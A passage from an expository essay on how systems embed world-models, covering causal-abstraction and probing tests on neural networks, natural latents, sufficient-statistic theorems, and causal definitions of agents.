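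Noise causes the opposite problem. If one input can take the machine from state y to either of two states, both must carry the same belief, since Bayes' rule gives only one posterior. In a finite machine where noise could turn any state into any other, every state would have to carry the same belief, so the machine would allow only trivial interpretations. The exact condition therefore fits bacteria poorly, because their internal chemistry is very noisy. Virgo and colleagues leave approximate inference to future work.

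Their position is between Wentworth's and the commenter's. In their view, a given interpretation is either consistent or not, and one could in principle find out which by measuring the machine. Which consistent interpretation to adopt is partly a choice, because the machine's dynamics don't single one out, although Virgo and colleagues allow that a designer's intentions or the history of natural selection might. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) later took up Dennett's idea more directly in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, which gives a framework for attributing goals as well as beliefs.

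### Tests on neural networks

If a system *uses* a model, the rest of the system should respond to it as a model. Suppose someone secretly changed the seismologist's total from 0 to 3. If the total works as a degree of belief, the seismologist should now act as though both sensors had fired. Researchers can run the same kind of experiment on neural networks by changing the activations (the numbers passed between layers) and watching the output.

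This is the basis of causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. The researcher picks a variable in the algorithm and a part of the network that supposedly represents it, then copies that part's value from a run on one input into a run on another. If the network implements the algorithm, its output should change as the algorithm's would under the same swap. Usually the variable isn't stored in particular neurons, so the researcher first transforms the activations with an invertible function called an alignment map, which has a role much like G's.

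In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that, under a few assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that performs the task if any invertible map is allowed. The most important assumption is that each layer is one-to-one in the input, so it loses no information. The log passed because it also lost no information. The theorem shows that such maps exist, but not that they can be learned from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues also trained some maps.

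Sutter and colleagues used language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm's hidden variable was whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a flexible non-linear map, the 410-million-parameter model matched the algorithm almost perfectly on held-out tests at every stage of training, although it only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Even models with random weights matched perfectly. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained. But for a different task and a small network, the match with one algorithm stayed at around 50% even with the non-linear map, which they attribute to the map's limited capacity.

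Linear maps can mislead too. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on sequences from a process with three hidden states. An ideal predictor keeps track of a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given everything seen so far. These beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. A linear regression from the network's 64-dimensional activations to the beliefs recovered the fractal closely. When Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to a point, so the regression hadn't simply imposed the shape.

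In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested whether the same trained network uses what such readouts find. They ran it on every possible sequence of one to eight tokens and fitted two linear readouts. One used ordinary least squares, which minimizes the error. The other used ridge regression, which also penalizes large weights, and they chose the strength of the penalty by how well interventions worked. They compared both with distributed alignment search, which searches for the directions in the activations that best control the output. Then they moved the activations to change the belief and checked whether the network's next-token predictions changed to match.

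| Method | Error in reading the belief | Error in predictions after intervention | Variance of activations along the directions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 |

The most accurate readout was useless for controlling the network. Its directions were almost at right angles to the ones that worked. Emneby and colleagues explain this with the formula for the weight that regression puts on each independent direction in the activations:

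w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

Here cov is the direction's covariance with the belief, σ² is its variance, n is the number of samples and λ is the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty, a direction that hardly varies gets a huge weight if it has even a slight correlation with the belief. This makes the decoding function steep, as in the AND example. In the trained network, one direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ had 91.5% of the readout's squared weight. Testing on new sequences didn't expose the problem, because the least-squares readout still decoded beliefs about ten times more accurately than the ridge readout. The penalty removes this failure, but it doesn't guarantee that the network uses the remaining directions.

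Larger models seem to keep track of beliefs as well. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 tokens from 40 processes with hidden states, without training the models on them. Ordinary least-squares readouts recovered the belief states from new positions in the sequence, with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect. Some of that accuracy is easy to achieve, since even when the models read independent random tokens, a readout could often recover the beliefs an observer would have formed from the last few tokens surprisingly well.

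Their interventions worked better than Emneby and colleagues' least-squares ones. When they changed the activations at the last ten positions to match a different belief, the models' predictions moved toward those the new belief implied, especially when the change was made in the final third of the layers. Inserting random beliefs didn't have this effect. Their interventions may have worked better because they chose the changes using a separate regression from beliefs to activations, which doesn't inflate directions that barely vary.

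Even so, it's hard to be sure that the models use beliefs. The next-token probabilities are a linear function of the belief state, so changing the belief usually changes these probabilities too, and they could be causing the effect. In the process that Shai and colleagues used, the two are linearly equivalent, so no linear readout can show which one a network represents. In other processes, different beliefs can imply the same next-token probabilities, so the belief state contains extra information. Balcells and colleagues changed this extra information and could still detect the change in later layers, but it remains unresolved whether it affects the models' predictions beyond the current token.

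## From embedded models to abstraction and agent detection

The word "embedded" in Wentworth's title puzzled one commenter, who hadn't expected a post with that title to make sense in a Cartesian model. In AI alignment, "embedded" usually describes an agent that is part of the environment it reasons about, with no clean line between the two. *Cartesian agent-environment boundary* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes the alternative, in which only sensory information can enter the agent and only motor outputs can leave it. Eating a mushroom that changes how you think would violate this boundary, and so would dropping an anvil on your own head. The seismologist's procedure seems to fit the Cartesian model, since sensor readings go in, a total comes out, and nothing interferes with the addition.

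Wentworth replied that it also makes sense without one. You can pick a small chunk of a big computation at random and ask whether that chunk embeds a naive Bayes model. Nobody has to decide beforehand where the agent ends and the environment begins, so the test could help detect "agenty subsystems".

That's true, but a search would be harder than it sounds. Someone still has to choose the inputs and output of each chunk, and there are about 166 billion ways to choose one output and three inputs from a computation with 1,000 intermediate values. Far too many chunks would also satisfy the embedding equation. A supermarket till that adds up prices satisfies it, with each price as a score, and so does the weighted sum in every unit of an ordinary neural network.

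A system can have a real model of the world without being an agent. In early 2020, Wentworth wrote the structure of an agent as (A → B) → A. The agent has a model, A → B, that predicts the results B of its own actions A, and it uses this model to choose A. The seismologist's naive Bayes model doesn't include actions. It gives the probability that a sensor fires during an earthquake, but not what would happen if the seismologist evacuated the town. An agent needs predictions about the results of its actions, some preference among those results, and a mechanism that turns both into behavior.

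### Maps and map-makers

In the same exchange, Wentworth said he thought the problems of embedded agents reduce to problems of abstraction, and within days he wrote this up in *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* (2019). He uses "abstraction" to mean throwing away information about a system while keeping enough to answer some class of questions. A street map of New York omits the potholes and water mains but still lets you work out the distance from Times Square to the Met. An agent inside the world has to abstract because its model must be smaller than the world it represents.

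The essay lists several problems that a theory of abstraction should solve. One is to work out which territories a map might represent, given the map and the questions it can reliably be used to answer. This resembles the embedding equation, with f(x) as the map, although the essay doesn't discuss naive Bayes. Wentworth explains that such problems matter for alignment because he wants to be able to point at something in the world, identify it as a human, and have an AI work out its values and help satisfy them, which requires a way to recognize agents. He thought the hardest part would be recognizing the map-making processes inside them, and he put this on the critical path to a theory of embedded agency.

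A map-making process includes more than the function f. For the seismologist, it includes the ground, the sensors and the wiring, which together connect θ to earthquakes.

An embedded model can also change what it models, a problem the seismologist doesn't have. If Google's traffic map sends everyone down a quiet road, the road becomes congested. Wentworth suggested that the best map might then randomize its recommendations. A commenter worried that these probabilities could be fundamentally different from those that express uncertainty, and said it wasn't clear what sort of thing an embedded agent's beliefs should be. Wentworth was more confident that these beliefs would turn out to look like probabilities.

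### A probability as the smallest summary

On 1 September 2019, ten days after the naive Bayes post, Wentworth published a theorem about the simplest kind of map. He showed that, for data X and a single yes-or-no question q, the smallest summary of X that keeps all the information relevant to q is the probability P[q|X].

The proof first shows that P[q|X] contains all the information about q that is in the data X. Suppose you calculate that P[q|X] is 0.7 and then lose the data. You should still give q a probability of 0.7, because q is true in 70% of the cases, weighted by probability, where the data lead to that number. The proof then shows that any other summary S(X) that loses nothing relevant to q contains at least as much information as P[q|X]. Once you know S(X), the rest of the data can't change your probability for q, so P[q|X] = P[q|S(X)], and you can compute the probability from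 S(X).

Ten equally reliable sensors can produce 1,024 patterns of readings, but a naive Bayes reasoner arrives at only eleven different probabilities, one for each possible number of sensors that fire, from zero to ten.

The theorem also suggests a principled way to exclude the constant solution, although Wentworth doesn't make this connection. Suppose we require f(x) to be the smallest lossless summary according to the model we attribute to the system. Then G must be one-to-one, since otherwise the output would preserve a distinction that is irrelevant under the model, so a constant G fails whenever f varies. But this doesn't solve the problem of the assistant's log. We could no longer interpret a complete log of ten sensors as a model in which all ten are equally reliable, but we could still interpret it as one in which their reliability differs slightly.

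One commenter objected that P[q|X] depends on a prior, which didn't come from the data, and compared choosing a prior to choosing the origin of a coordinate system. Wentworth basically accepted this and said he hadn't meant to get rid of priors. The commenter then asked what a prior could be without an agent that has beliefs, since Wentworth had written that his interpretation made sense even without agents. I think the objection is right about the values of P[q|X] but not about which data sets share the same value. Changing the prior adds the same constant to the log odds for every data set, so two data sets that gave the same probability before will still give the same probability as each other.

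### Solving for the summary instead of the model

In 2021 Wentworth used the theorem as the first step in generalizing the classical Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem. To estimate the mean and variance of a normal distribution from a million samples, you need to keep only two numbers, the sample mean and the sample variance. Together they form a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps all the information in the data about the unknown parameters. The classical theorem identifies the distributions that allow a summary of fixed size, no matter how many independent samples are drawn.

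Wentworth's simplest generalization drops the assumption that all the observations have the same distribution. He imagines scientists who estimate some physical constants from many different experiments. If T(x) is the summary and θ₀ is a fixed reference value, his proof arrives at

F_θ(T(x)) = Σᵢ ln(P[xᵢ|θ] / P[xᵢ|θ₀])

This has the same form as the embedding equation, with the prior absorbed into F, but the unknowns are different. In 2019 the system's output was known and the evidence scores were unknown. Here the evidence scores come from the model, and the problem is to find a small summary T from which some F can recover their sum. The resemblance is mathematical, and Wentworth doesn't mention the earlier equation.

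The theorem says that if the observations are continuous and independent given θ, a summary consisting of D numbers can exist only if

P[x|θ] = (1/Z(θ)) · exp(u(θ) · Σ_{i∉E} gᵢ(xᵢ)) · Π_{i∉E} P[xᵢ|θ₀] · Π_{i∈E} P[xᵢ|θ]

Here u(θ) and each gᵢ(xᵢ) are lists of at most D numbers, Z(θ) normalizes the distribution, and E is a set of at most D exceptions. For every observation outside E, the evidence score is the product of a part that depends on the hypothesis and a part that depends on the reading, plus a term that doesn't depend on the reading. The same running total of the gᵢ can therefore be used for every hypothesis.

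Thermometers with normally distributed errors work this way. A reading x from a thermometer with error variance σ² has an evidence score of

(θ − θ₀) · x/σ² − (θ² − θ₀²)/(2σ²)

so the sum of x/σ² over all the thermometers is enough to compare any two temperatures. Now add one instrument whose errors follow a Cauchy distribution, which produces wild outliers much more often. Its score doesn't split in this way, so its reading has to be kept separately. It is an exception variable. A two-number summary can accommodate it, but twenty such instruments would need about twenty more numbers.

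A commenter asked what "dimension" meant in the theorem, since a strange enough function can pack any number of readings into one real number without losing any. The assistant's log packed readings this way on a small scale. The theorem needs some smoothness condition to exclude such functions.

Wentworth also extended the result to observations that affect each other directly, as long as each interacts with only a few others. The exceptions then occur in groups of neighboring observations. A circuit built from simple logic gates would have fewer than 36D exceptions, which is negligible if the circuit has millions of gates and the summary is short. He concluded that most abstractions should mostly have this exponential form.

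### Natural latents

All of this takes the hidden variable θ as given. But two observers could make identical predictions about the data while using completely different hidden variables, or latents. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one observer, Alice, can guarantee that her latent is a function of whatever latent the other, Bob, uses. They assume Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of the observations X₁ and X₂, and that each observer's latent fully explains the correlation between X₁ and X₂.

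A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** the observations are independent given Λ, so P[X, Λ] = P[Λ] · Πⱼ P[Xⱼ|Λ].
- **Redundancy:** each observation is enough on its own to determine Λ, exactly or approximately.

The first condition is the naive Bayes factorization, but the second has no counterpart in the 2019 post, which the paper doesn't cite. Temperature is the standard example of a natural latent. Two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium are approximately independent once you know the temperature, and you can estimate it precisely from either chunk.

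The main theorem is that any latent that satisfies mediation determines any latent that satisfies redundancy. Fixing the value of Bob's latent makes X₁ and X₂ independent. Alice's latent is a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, and these two functions always agree. Independent quantities can't always agree unless they are constant, so fixing Bob's latent also fixes Alice's, making hers a function of his.

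Alice gets this guarantee only if her latent satisfies the redundancy condition, which requires it to be a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, since fixing X₁ leaves no correlation to explain, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. The same argument applies to X₂. If both observers have natural latents, each latent is a function of the other.

The result survives approximation. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, a post commenting on the paper, proves it with standard inequalities about entropy, the uncertainty in a variable measured in bits. One such argument gives

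H(Λ_A|Λ_B) ≤ I(X₁; X₂|Λ_B) + H(Λ_A|X₁) + H(Λ_A|X₂)

The left side is the uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains once you know Bob's. The right side consists of the correlation that Bob's latent fails to explain and the uncertainty about Alice's latent that each observation leaves. Wentworth and Lorell's example uses two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin whose bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely. Let Alice's latent be whether the first batch had more heads than tails, and let Bob's be the coin's bias. The first batch determines Alice's latent, the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it, and the bias explains all the correlation between the batches. Knowing the bias therefore leaves at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent. Wentworth and Lorell's general formula gives a bound of 0.12 bits because it counts the larger redundancy error twice.

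Natural latents don't always exist. Two single flips of the coin have none, even approximately, because one flip gives too little information about the bias. The seismologist's θ has the same problem. With even prior odds, a reading from the better sensor reduces uncertainty about the earthquake only from one bit to about 0.72 bits. But with forty sensors of that quality, either half would leave less than 0.05 bits, and θ would be a good natural latent between the two halves. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations like this.

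This partly answers the complaint that too many models fit, but it starts from agreed probabilities for the observations, which the embedding equation doesn't provide. The theorem also doesn't limit how complicated the translation can be. If Bob's latent is a complete record of every molecule in one chunk of gas, Alice's temperature is a function of it, but computing that function takes most of the computation, as it did with the assistant's log. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited bandwidth to represent natural latents directly. This is plausible, but they offer it as an intuition, not a theorem. Wentworth had said in the 2022 AXRP interview that there was still no good way to get from a system's low-level dynamics to a description of how it models the world.

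A single latent also represents a whole world-model poorly. *Condensation*, a post about Sam Eisenstat's theory of the same name, describes the theory's goals and methods as similar to Wentworth's. Eisenstat's theory allows many latents, each shared by a different subset of the observations. Suppose some data points form four clusters, and the clusters form two pairs. A good condensation has a variable for the center of each cluster, another for the center of each pair, and perhaps one for a shape that all four clusters share. Any natural latent can be turned into a simple condensation, and the theorem that two natural latents must agree is a special case of a more general theorem about condensations.

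### Detecting agents by how they adapt

Wentworth returned to agents in *Abstraction 2020*, a series of posts in which he worked toward a theory of abstraction suitable for embedded agency. In one post, he argues that the Cartesian boundary is itself an abstraction. Up close, there are no well-defined input and output channels between an agent and its environment, and the distinction between the two makes sense only in a zoomed-out description.

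Another post in the series explains what the structure (A → B) → A predicts. Suppose someone can invest up to a dollar and always invests the full amount because the payout is good. An observer could explain this behavior equally well with a fixed rule to invest a dollar. To tell the two explanations apart, you can fix the payout so that it no longer depends on the investment. Someone who chooses using a model of the payout will then stop investing, while someone following the fixed rule will still invest a dollar.

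In *Formulating Reductive Agency in Causal Models* (January 2020), Wentworth asked how such a system could be built from parts that aren't agents. His partial answer was an outlier detector. For example, five very accurate thermometers could sit in the same bath, with a lamp that lights if one reading is far from the others. The lamp normally stays dark, but it lights if someone sets one of the readings by hand. In an abstract description, the lamp responds to a change in the causal model itself, because the water no longer controls that reading. Wentworth noted that this still isn't a full agent, since the detector's output isn't part of the model it responds to. The detector is also easy to fool, because setting all five readings to the same wrong value would leave the lamp dark.

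*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses interventions like the one on the payout to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. In the main example, a mouse on an icy floor can go left or right. It moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the cheese 70% of the time and going left 30%. If the experimenters move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, the mouse will start going left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it wouldn't change size if the pipe got wider.

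Their method can also identify the agent's goal. The mouse adapts to changes in the ice, but it would stop if its position had no effect on whether it gets the cheese, so position is only a means. Wentworth's equation gives no information about goals.

A system can pass either test and fail the other. A printed sheet of sensor scores embeds a naive Bayes model but never adapts to anything. A mouse that repeats whichever choice has worked more often would count as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' test, even if nothing in its brain represented the ice or the probable location of the cheese. Applying their test requires experiments on behavior and its consequences, while applying Wentworth's requires knowing the function that the system computes.

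Whether a system adapts also depends on how much of its history you include. An existing thermostat won't adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, so by this definition it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Likewise, Kenton and colleagues generally count the process of training a reinforcement learning system as an agent, but not the resulting frozen policy. This is awkward for anyone who wants to know whether a particular trained network is an agent, although Kenton and colleagues consider it an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

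The method still requires the modeler to choose variables in advance. According to a shorter post, also called *Discovering Agents*, whether a variable is a decision, a goal or neither depends on which variables the modeler includes. The algorithm also needs separate "mechanism" variables, such as the slipperiness of the ice, that experimenters can change. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticizes this requirement because the algorithm finds an agent in the mouse example when these variables are present and none when they are absent, even though the two causal models are essentially the same. It proposes an alternative that uses ordinary causal models and measures goal-directedness on a continuous scale, by how well assuming that a system is pursuing a goal predicts its behavior.
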